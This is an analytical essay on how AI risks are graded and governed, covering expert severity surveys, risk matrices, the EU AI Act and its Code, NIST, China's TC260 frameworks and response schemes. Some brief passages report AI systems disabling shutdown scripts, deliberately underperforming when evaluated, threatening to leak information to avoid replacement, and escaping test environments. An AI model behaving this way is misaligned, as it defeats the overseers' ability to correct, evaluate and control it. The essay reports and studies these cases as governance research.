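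Averaging the levels is misleading because each one-level increase represents a roughly hundredfold or greater increase in dollar losses. It is a bit like averaging the number of zeros in each loss, so an enormous loss counts for little more than a moderate one. Statisticians call this kind of scale ordinal because its numbers rank the levels without measuring the distance between them.

MIT FutureTech also plots the risks on a chart, with mean severity on one axis and the chance of at least substantial harm on the other. A and B would have the same mean severity, but that chance would be 100% for A and only 50% for B. A reader would conclude that A was more urgent.

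The top five risks show a milder version of the same pattern. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. Ranking the risks by chance of catastrophe would move false information out of the top five. The risks above it would include AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, at about 17%.

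A risk matrix, the grid of likelihood against severity that Sætra and Danaher used, can fail in a similar way. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that organisations used such grids for everything from terrorism to highway construction, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions. According to Talbot's (2018) summary, Cox found that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that every risk in a cell gets the same rating. A $100 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss would both fall in the catastrophic column, although the second is a hundred times larger.

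A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose an organisation scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A 90% chance of losing $50 million might score 5 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a total of 15. A 5% chance of losing $100 billion might score 1 and 5, for a total of 5. The first risk looks three times as serious, but its expected loss is $45 million, compared with $5 billion for the second.

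The designer could avoid this error by colouring every catastrophic cell red, but then a 5% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance would look equally bad. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that Cox worked out when a matrix ranks risks in the same order as the underlying numbers, and that many people wrongly assume it always does. The hardest pairs to rank combine a common, milder harm with a rare, extreme one. Discrimination and human extinction, the two risks that Sætra and Danaher placed on their matrix, are such a pair.

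Talbot, a risk practitioner, still defends the matrix because it can keep a workshop on track and draw managers' attention to the biggest risks, although inexperienced or biased users can easily get misleading ratings from it. It seems reasonable for starting a discussion, but it's a poor basis for a close decision between two risks or for the severity tiers in laws and company frameworks.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the scores with ranges of real quantities and probability distributions that show the uncertainty. The Delphi study partly does this. Its experts gave a probability for every severity level, so readers can look at the chance of catastrophe instead of the average. The paper's approach is harder to apply to lost rights, which have no natural unit.

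### How much weight the percentages can bear

The chance of catastrophe is more informative than the average, but Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts think and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes one of the researchers, Peter Slattery: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen." Saeri and colleagues used 10% only as a reference line for comparing the risks, and small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it.

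The same team nevertheless argues that many risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cites American guidelines on dam safety. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. These comparisons rely too heavily on the 10% line, which is only a reference line. Engineers can check their estimates for dams and aircraft against long records of failures, but no such record exists for most of these AI risks. Still, even if the panel's highest figures were ten times too high, the true chance would be about 2%. That would be alarming for a million deaths, but much less so for a $100 billion loss, which is under a thousandth of annual world output.

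The figures may be too high. Experts rated severity only in their own fields, where they may be especially worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and some had nominated themselves for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, as well as earlier research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. They still chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

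One question partly avoids the problem because it let every expert choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8% and power centralisation second with 23.5%, so both were often chosen even by experts from other fields. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking or care about things the rubric doesn't capture.

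Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, while the panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is at least 60 times higher. Saeri and colleagues reply that the definitions differ. One tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at a million deaths and also counted large financial losses or political damage. They add that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude".

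The first reply is sound, because an AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far below the tournament's threshold. However, the reply doesn't show that the definitions explain the whole gap. Agreement within an order of magnitude is also a loose standard, since it would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

Combining the percentages can also mislead readers, and the researchers warn against it. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but these categories overlap, and one disaster could set off another. A biological weapon made with AI's help, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

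It is also unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. One of them described a statistical estimate of kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die waiting. The expert asked how many of those deaths should count against the estimate if the alternative is a blood test that the same patients can't afford. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, Vasco Grilo commented that AI might not have increased the risks at all if experts would have given similar probabilities for harm from all causes. The study can't rule that out, because the experts weren't asked to make a comparison with a world without AI.

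### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked who could be harmed by each risk and who should address it. They distinguished seven groups, including AI developers, the organisations that deploy AI, the people who use it, and "affected stakeholders", who may never use a system but are affected by its decisions. In the Workday case, the employer deploys the software and the rejected applicant is an affected stakeholder.

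Experts judged users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders' responsibility was rated only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received the highest responsibility ratings, 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data had low vulnerability ratings, typically 2. Among industries, experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed, and they gave healthcare a high rating for discrimination.

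A gap between vulnerability and responsibility can be acceptable. Airline passengers, for example, can't inspect the engines, so manufacturers and regulators are responsible for safety. Aviation has binding standards, enforcement and liability to make those parties act, but Saeri and colleagues worry that the equivalents for AI are weak or missing. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The researchers conclude that voluntary action isn't enough and suggest regulation, liability, mandatory insurance or transparency rules. Their argument from incentives is plausible, but the ratings don't test whether any of those measures would work.

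The responsibility ratings are also hard to interpret, because each one combines how far a group ought to act, how able it is to act and how much it contributes to the harm. A regulator would want to know whether an AI developer scored highly because it caused a problem or because nobody else has the skills to fix it.

Experts disagreed most about groups in the middle. On discrimination, one argued that users should bear more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose models, much as people who commit crimes with knives are more to blame than the manufacturers. Another pointed out that cloud providers decide which bias-detection tools to offer and what to charge, so a small software firm may switch on whatever comes with the platform. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes over vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence could resolve them. They don't expect more data to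 settle whether a cloud provider should answer for a biased hiring tool on its servers, because that is mostly a question of values.

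## How frameworks grade risks and match duties to the grade

Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for a biased hiring tool even while experts disagree about it. Most do so by sorting AI systems, models or risks into tiers and attaching heavier duties to the higher tiers. The usual justification is proportionality, but lawyers and risk managers test for it differently.

### Two tests of proportionality

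In EU law, a measure must be suitable, meaning it can achieve its aim, and necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. Its disadvantages must also not be out of proportion to what it achieves. The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Fedesa* (1990), when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The test protects people and companies from public authorities, so an authority that wants a strict rule has to justify it.

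Risk managers start from the risk and ask how much effort it deserves. British safety law expects employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained what this means. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Roughly:

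omit a precaution only if cost > g × reduction in expected harm

Here g is greater than 1, but the law doesn't fix its value. If g is 3, a company must spend up to $3 million to prevent $1 million of expected harm.

Suppose a government wants investigators to be able to search AI conversations to help prevent attacks. It could make developers store all of their 100 million users' conversations for five years, or only those that an automatic filter flags. Storing everything costs an extra $2 million a year and prevents an extra $5 million of expected harm. Under the ALARP test, developers should store everything, because the added benefit exceeds the added cost.

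A court applying the legal test could well reject that plan. Storing everything is suitable, and may even be necessary, since the filter catches less. But keeping the private conversations of 100 million people, nearly all of them innocent, is a great intrusion for a modest gain, so it is probably excessive. The tests give different results because the calculation in *Edwards* covers the employer's money, time and trouble but not the users' privacy. A risk manager could add a monetary value for lost privacy, but someone would have to choose that value.

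Each test also has a weakness. The legal test can stop a government from doing too much, but it seldom helps when a government does nothing. ALARP is useful against inaction, but it can justify almost any intrusion that costs little.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Zacherl (2025), mostly follows the risk managers' approach, under which companies should examine a model more closely the greater its risks. It also lets smaller companies report in less detail because their capacity is limited. That is fair to small companies, but their models can be as dangerous as those from large ones.

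### How the EU AI Act grades uses and models

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but legislators did most of the grading in advance, according to what people use a system for. A company that sells hiring software therefore doesn't have to estimate probability or severity to find its software's tier.

| Tier | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
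| Prohibited | Software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Software that screens job applications | Strict duties for the company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it |
| Transparency duties | A customer-service chatbot, a deepfake | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No duties specific to the tier |

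The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and it must also be clear to applicants that they are talking to a machine.

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act exempts a system with a listed use if it does only a minor task and poses no significant risk. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as those that rank applicants by predicted suitability. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, but the grading is already clear enough for companies to prepare.

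Grading by use works badly for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write advertisements, screen CVs and answer questions about viruses. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. Its provider must meet transparency and copyright duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

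The amount of computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. A provider may therefore argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier, and the European Commission can add a model that used less computation if it is capable enough.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. The Code provides a procedure for deciding that. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and signing isn't conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

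Every signatory has to assess the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The company first writes scenarios of how this could happen, then defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. One tier might cover models that can help a novice make a known weapon, and the next might cover models that can replace the experts needed to make a new one. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities, so that the company always has a higher tier to watch for.

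For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate shows whether the company has enough time to build the next safeguards. If they take a year to build, for example, and the company expects to need them in eight months, it is already late.

The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm and applies its acceptance criteria, the rules it set in advance for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because a tier describes only what the model can do, the company uses these criteria to decide whether it may release the model with a given set of safeguards. Anthropic released its September 2026 model with blocks on dangerous requests despite its finding about known weapons, so it evidently considered the remaining risk acceptable.

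The decision has to include a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, users can get around safeguards, and models can improve after testing. For example, a company might consider a model too dangerous once novices who use it complete 40% of the steps in a laboratory exercise. With a margin of ten percentage points, the company would act at 30%. Under the Code, the company chooses the size of the margin and has to explain its choice.

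If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must address it before going ahead. It can restrict or withhold the model and add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment. These steps are sensible, but their output can be vague because the Code allows estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". It also allows risk matrices, even though they handle rare, extreme harms poorly.

Some duties also depend on which other models are available. A signatory doesn't have to apply the Code's security measures to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. Thieves would gain little by stealing the weaker model, so it needs less protection.

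CSET considers it critical that companies define their criteria beforehand, so that they can't relax them just before a release. A company can still lower its standards by updating its criteria, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

A larger weakness is that each company chooses how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf. Having to choose and justify a limit would still be progress, since assessments that CSET cited in 2025 found that almost no developer had defined one.

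### NIST's open limit and the companies' narrow ones

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two employers could follow its guidance carefully and still accept different gaps between groups of applicants, perhaps half a percentage point at one and five at the other.

A fixed limit would be more consistent, but a good one is hard to choose. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring under which they would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The 2.12-point gap between White and Black names that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo could pass or fail this test, depending on the selection rates. If the rate for White names were 30%, the rate for Black names would be 27.88%, or 93% as high, and the tool would pass. If the rate for White names were 6%, the rate for Black names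 would be 3.88%, or 65% as high, and the tool would fail.

The same gap in points can thus be small for one job and large for another. That is a good argument against setting a single number for every sector, and so for NIST's approach. But a rejected applicant then can't point to any limit in NIST's framework that the employer has broken.

AI developers' own frameworks mostly set limits for catastrophic harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reached the "High" threshold needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development too. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment set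 two similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and hiring bias would not move a model across any of the thresholds in either document.

This narrow scope has a reasonable explanation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, and prioritizing prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. Bias also depends heavily on how an employer uses a model, so a developer can't determine with one test whether the model is biased.

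But if hundreds of hiring tools run on the same model, they may share its biases, and the developer is the only company that can correct them all at once. The developer may well test for bias before release, but without a threshold for bias, its own framework doesn't require it to act on a bad result.

### China's five levels

China is building one grading method that covers everyday and extreme risks. On July 15, 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released a draft standard for grading AI applications, which China Briefing (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, summarises. A company first classifies its application in three ways:

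- the setting, such as finance, healthcare or education
- the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously
- how capable and autonomous the system is

The company then assesses the probability and severity of harm and assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains, namely cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

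If several levels could apply, the strictest one applies. For example, a system rated level 1 in four domains and level 4 in ethics is level 4 overall, even though its average is 1.6. The rule therefore avoids the main problem with ranking risks by mean severity, which is that low scores can hide a high one. However, a system rated level 4 in all five domains would get the same grade, and all the requirements of a high level could apply because of one doubtful score.

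TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which followed in September, is a broader guide. It grades risks by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches measures to the grade. The five-level scale was already in the previous edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025).

Framework 3.0 places algorithmic discrimination among the risks inherent in AI technology and loss of human control among those that arise from AI's wider effects on society. It also adds categories for robots and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One reason for concern is that, according to industry reports TC260 describes, models have disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately done worse on tests when they detected that they were being evaluated.

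Neither document is binding. In a state-television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said regulators can use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. Wen favours a "dynamic balance", with stricter safeguards where developers find higher risks and lighter ones where risks are lower. National standards like the draft are also normally voluntary, but China Briefing notes that regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. State-owned companies may also require suppliers to meet them.

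Discrimination and loss of control appear in the same list, but officials don't necessarily give them the same priority. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), which discusses the 2025 edition, observed that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules, while discrimination played a supplementary role. It also noted that TC260 expected regulators in each sector to adapt the grading to their own field, so the same risk could bring different duties in banking and in healthcare.

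Including probability in the grade can also lower the priority of a severe risk. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking makes sense only if the safeguards wouldn't take years to build.

### One CV-screening tool under both schemes

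Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier model and sells it to a retailer, which uses it to rank applicants for jobs in its shops. The table shows who would have each of the main duties.

| Company | In the EU | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Systemic-risk tier: test the model for large-scale dangers, secure it, and inform companies that build on it | Voluntary guidance on developing models and algorithms |
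| Software company | High-risk tier, as provider: manage risks, check data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the tool for human oversight | Grade the tool on the five-level scale; voluntary guidance on building and running applications |
| Retailer | High-risk tier, as deployer: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it | Voluntary guidance on using AI; binding duties under data-protection law |

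In the EU, both layers of the Act apply, but to different companies. The software company must show that its tool meets the high-risk requirements before selling it. For recruitment tools, the company normally does this check itself. It depends on the model developer for much of the information it needs. Under the Code, the developer has to answer a justified request for further details within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. If the software company modifies the model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one, its transparency commitments under the Code cover only the modification.

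A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain what part the tool played in the decision. Unlike a public employer, the retailer doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

If the retailer skips the software company and has a manager paste CVs into a general chatbot, using the chatbot for recruitment makes it a high-risk system and gives the retailer the duties of a provider. The retailer would need a risk-management system and technical documentation, even though the manager set up the process in five minutes. Many small employers probably don't know that they could take on these duties.

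The EU scheme also has a gap when the underlying model is biased. The software company has to deal with the bias even though it usually can't retrain the model. The model's developer has to consider systemic risks to fundamental rights, but the experts who chaired work on the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Hiring bias would hardly qualify, because a model from 2023 already showed it.

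In China, an assessment would determine the tool's level. For example, an assessor might rate it low for the physical world, general for information and relatively serious for ethics, which would make it relatively serious overall. If the tool rejected applicants by itself instead of advising a recruiter, its greater autonomy could raise the level. In the EU, it would be high-risk either way.

A higher grade wouldn't yet create binding duties by itself. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), under Framework 3.0 companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, while government agencies focus on rules, standards and monitoring. TC260 has also drafted ethics guidelines for developers, service providers and users, according to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

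The retailer's firmest obligations come from the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies whatever the tool's level. The retailer must assess the impact of automated decisions beforehand and keep them fair and transparent. An applicant can refuse a significant decision made by software alone. According to China Briefing, fines under this law can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

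### What tiers can miss

Any tier needs a boundary, and nearly identical systems will fall on either side of it. The EU presumes systemic risk for a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations but not for one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵, although a 2% difference in computation barely affects what a model can do.

Tier boundaries also encourage companies to aim just below them. China Briefing advises companies to design products around a target tier, because changing a live product costs more. A company can reach a lower tier by adding human review, which makes the product safer, or by merely rewriting the description of what the product is for, which does not.

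With a fixed computing threshold, companies know beforehand which duties they have. Qiao and colleagues instead define frontier AI by its capabilities. Their definition is closer to what matters, but it would be harder to enforce against a company that disputed its model's abilities. As a reasonable compromise, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter suggested keeping the computing threshold for now, giving companies a fast way to contest it, and exploring thresholds based on capability. The Code also requires lighter tests at chosen points throughout development, so that companies look for danger between full assessments.

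Grading schemes can miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. The gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's recommendations would mean 21,200 fewer interviews per million applications from people with distinctively Black names, an average loss of about a fiftieth of an interview per applicant. The EU scheme covers this case because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, regardless of how many people a tool affects. It does less about unlisted uses. An assistant that gave 50 million people slightly worse nutrition advice might only be required to disclose that it is a machine.

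Framework 3.0 is better suited to such cases because scale is one of its grading factors. But grading by scale can understate harm to small groups. A tool that assesses only a few thousand disabled applicants would score low on scale however badly it treated them. A safer rule would let a large number of users raise a system's grade but never let a small number lower it.

Frameworks that grade risk only by intended use miss dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, because no company sells a model for that purpose. Grading only by capability would overlook simple systems used in sensitive settings. The Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring software was far less capable than a frontier model, but it contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

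The EU grades risk in two layers, and China combines setting and capability in one grade. Either is better than grading on a single factor. AI agents are harder to grade because much of the danger comes from what they have permission to do. A company could connect a well-tested model to its payment system for a use that isn't on the EU's list. The model's developer would have met its duties, and the company would have few duties under the Act, even though a mistake could empty an account. TC260 treats excessive permissions as a separate risk, which seems wise.

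Some critics reject grading risks to rights. Access Now, a digital-rights group, argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights instead of risks. On this view, an applicant has a right to equal treatment, and it makes no sense to call a violation "minimal" or weigh it against the cost of preventing it.

Risk tiers determine how much a company has to check a system before anyone complains. It would be wasteful to demand the same checks for a spam filter as for a recruitment tool. The tiers don't change the right not to be discriminated against, so an employer that discriminates breaks the law whether it uses a spreadsheet or a high-risk system. The plaintiffs in the Workday case, for example, rely on discrimination law that has no AI tiers.

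Discrimination law also involves some weighing. In the EU, an employer may use a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary, a standard close to the legal test of proportionality. But, apart from narrow exceptions, the employer can't justify treating a woman worse because she is a woman, however much it would cost to stop.

The critics have a stronger case about residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a company has taken its precautions. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge that this risk is acceptable. The rule is familiar from machinery, where engineers can agree on how often a guard may fail. Under the same rule, a company that makes a CV-screening tool decides how much risk of unequal treatment is acceptable for people who never chose its product.

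## Choosing the kind and timing of a response

A risk tier mainly determines how much effort a company has to make. It leaves open what the company should do and when, and equally severe risks can need quite different responses. Suppose criminals using cloned voices steal $10 million a year from a bank's customers, and a hospital group loses the same amount because its doctors have become worse at reading scans after years of relying on AI. The bank can reduce the losses this week by delaying suspicious transfers and warning customers. Retraining doctors takes longer, so the hospital group has to notice the decline early and make sure doctors regularly practise without the software.

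### Four situations

The November 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues contains a simple scheme for choosing between such responses, based on urgency and potential consequences. They wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, and it covers only non-military uses of advanced AI. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast similar harm can spread and how much time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

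| | Consequences fairly localised | Consequences widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid containment | Safeguards before deployment |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management | Long-term monitoring |

In rapid containment, platforms and institutions share reports to recognise similar incidents, block misuse and warn people who may be affected next. Long-term monitoring means tracking how AI affects different occupations and groups as its use grows, then adjusting training, teaching or support for people who change jobs.

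Safeguards before deployment start with tests for dangerous abilities and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Depending on the results, the developer may restrict the system or postpone its release. The developer also prepares ways to intervene after release, such as letting a human take over or returning to an earlier version. Routine management relies on human review, user feedback and periodic checks. An organisation should reconsider this approach if the system's use expands a lot, the system enters a high-impact setting or similar incidents accumulate.

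Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for either dimension, so they avoid the odd equivalents in the Delphi study's severity scale. But two regulators could agree on every fact about a fraud with 5,000 victims and still disagree about whether its consequences are localised. A company that prefers routine management can argue for low ratings, and nobody can cite a threshold to refute it.

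The scheme also leaves out probability, so a likely risk and a very unlikely one can fall in the same box. This omission matters less for choosing a kind of response than for deciding how much to spend on it.

### Where five AI risks fit

Qiao and colleagues point out that risks in the same broad area can belong in different boxes. Risks can also move between boxes as abilities spread and safeguards improve. The table gives one reasonable placement of five risks.

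| Risk | Urgency | Potential consequences | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | High: frequent and easy to copy | Usually one person's or firm's money | Rapid containment |
| Hiring discrimination | High: occurring now, and many employers may use one tool | One job at a time, but losses can add up | Rapid containment, plus audits to find it |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Lower: builds up over years | Widespread and slow to reverse | Long-term monitoring |
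| AI-enabled cyberattack | High: spreads fast and leaves little time | From one shop to a region's hospitals | Safeguards before deployment for the most capable models |
| Loss of control | Disputed | Possibly global and permanent | Safeguards before deployment |

Voice-clone fraud is the easiest risk to match with a response. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to imitate senior US officials, hoping to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Warning people about earlier calls can protect those who receive later ones. An attacker who used a cloned voice to order an engineer to shut down a power station would need a different response, even though the technique is the same.

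The right response to hiring discrimination is harder to choose. Audits have to come first, because nobody can contain a problem before noticing it. Rapid containment then seems suitable, since an employer can stop using a biased tool, reassess the applications and compensate the people affected.

The consequences may also not be localised. If most employers in a town use the same tool, it may reject the same woman twenty times. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) warns that the way regulators prioritise risks rests on value judgements and can reproduce existing power structures. A regulator who counts each rejection separately is making such a judgement, perhaps without realising it. Routine management would suit a tool that only schedules interviews, because a mistake can usually be fixed with an apology and a new appointment.

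Loss of skills suits long-term monitoring because the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tool that could give them the answers. These students did better during practice, but in an exam without the tool they scored about 17% lower than students who had not used AI. A second version of the tool, which gave hints designed by teachers, largely avoided this loss, so adjusting a product early can help protect skills. The experiment doesn't show what happens to working adults over decades.

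Employment figures are even harder to interpret. The Bank of Korea found that 285,000 fewer people aged 15–29 had jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022, and that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. It could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. Better data may eventually make this possible, which is a reason to keep monitoring. But if the last people who can teach a skill will retire in three years, there is little time to intervene, and monitoring alone would be a mistake.

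Different kinds of cyberattack call for different responses. A familiar attack on one shop needs rapid containment. If a model might help disable a power grid, its developer has to find out before release whether it can. Such models have already carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defenders. Damage can also spread through shared suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, so one failure could disrupt several banks at once.

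The placement of loss of control is the most open to dispute. Models have crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems, although in Anthropic's cases the cause was a badly configured test. In simulated companies, some models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. These cases are evidence of worrying behaviour, but they don't show that a model could permanently escape human control.

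The urgency is therefore low if judged by harm already occurring, but could be extremely high if judged by the time people would have to intervene after a failure. Qiao and colleagues give no rule for combining the two measures. Someone who expects very advanced AI around 2050 could reasonably choose long-term monitoring for now. Qiao and colleagues want particular emphasis on pre-deployment safeguards for any advance that could lead towards superintelligence. This seems safer, since monitoring helps only if a warning comes while people can still act on it.

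### Serious harms that people neglect because they come late

Researchers on environmental and technological hazards faced the same problem much earlier. In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn assessed risks by nine criteria: the probability of damage, its extent, how uncertain these estimates are, how widely the damage spreads, how long it persists, whether people can reverse it, how long it takes to appear, whether the risk falls unfairly on some people, and how much public protest it is likely to cause. They used these criteria to describe six classes of risk, named after Greek myths.

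| Class | Pattern | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very great damage, low probability | Nuclear accident | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Great damage, uncertain probability | Earthquake | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Runaway greenhouse effect | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Widespread, persistent damage that is hard to reverse | Long-lasting chemical pollutants | Precautionary |
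| Cassandra | Probable and serious damage that comes late | Gradual climate change | Deliberative |
| Medusa | Little damage but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Deliberative |

The risk-based strategy is to estimate the risks and reduce the largest first, which works if experts can estimate them reasonably well. When the estimates are too uncertain to rank the risks, Klinke and Renn recommend precaution, such as limiting where and for how long anyone takes the risk. The deliberative strategy is for cases in which people disagree about what a risk means or fail to take it seriously. Officials, experts and affected people then have to discuss the risk and agree on who will act.

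A Cassandra risk is probable and serious, and experts know it, but the harm is so far off that others ignore it. It is named after Cassandra, who foresaw the fall of Troy but was not believed. People ignore such risks partly because of present bias, the human tendency to give too much weight to immediate gains and losses. Political incentives also discourage early action, because a minister who pays for training today bears the cost while a successor gets the credit.

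This class exposes a weakness in the World Internet Conference's scheme, which recommends monitoring as the response to harms that build up slowly. Monitoring is useful while people don't know how bad a harm will be. Once they do know, another study can become a way to postpone action, and they need an institution with the money and the duty to act. Loss of skills isn't clearly a Cassandra risk yet, because there is still little evidence of lasting decline. If monitoring confirms the decline, a health ministry could require hospitals to give doctors a fixed number of hours to practice without AI.

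The six classes fit some AI risks better than others. Loss of control resembles a Pythia risk, since experts can't confidently estimate either its probability or its extent. Hiring discrimination fits none of the classes well because Klinke and Renn mostly had large physical hazards in mind. Their criterion of unfair distribution does apply to it, but the newer scheme by Qiao and colleagues has no equivalent. Adding the criterion to that scheme would stop a regulator from overlooking errors that mostly affect one minority.

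In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) later applied their approach to systemic risks, using the term more broadly than the EU does. Such risks are complex, uncertain and ambiguous, and their effects spread beyond the area where they began. "Ambiguous" means that people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a risk is tolerable. One AI risk can have all these features and need several strategies. For example, to prevent attacks on hospitals, engineers can fix the most dangerous known weaknesses, developers can limit access to a model whose abilities they don't fully understand, and hospitals and the public can debate how much inconvenience the added security is worth.

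### Speed, irreversibility and reporting deadlines in the EU

The EU Code of Practice, in the text Zacherl reproduces, applies similar criteria to the most advanced models. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Six further characteristics help companies to identify such risks. Three of them concern timing and consequences:

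- high velocity, when harm could develop faster than anyone can limit it
- cascading effects, when one risk sets off others
- harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse

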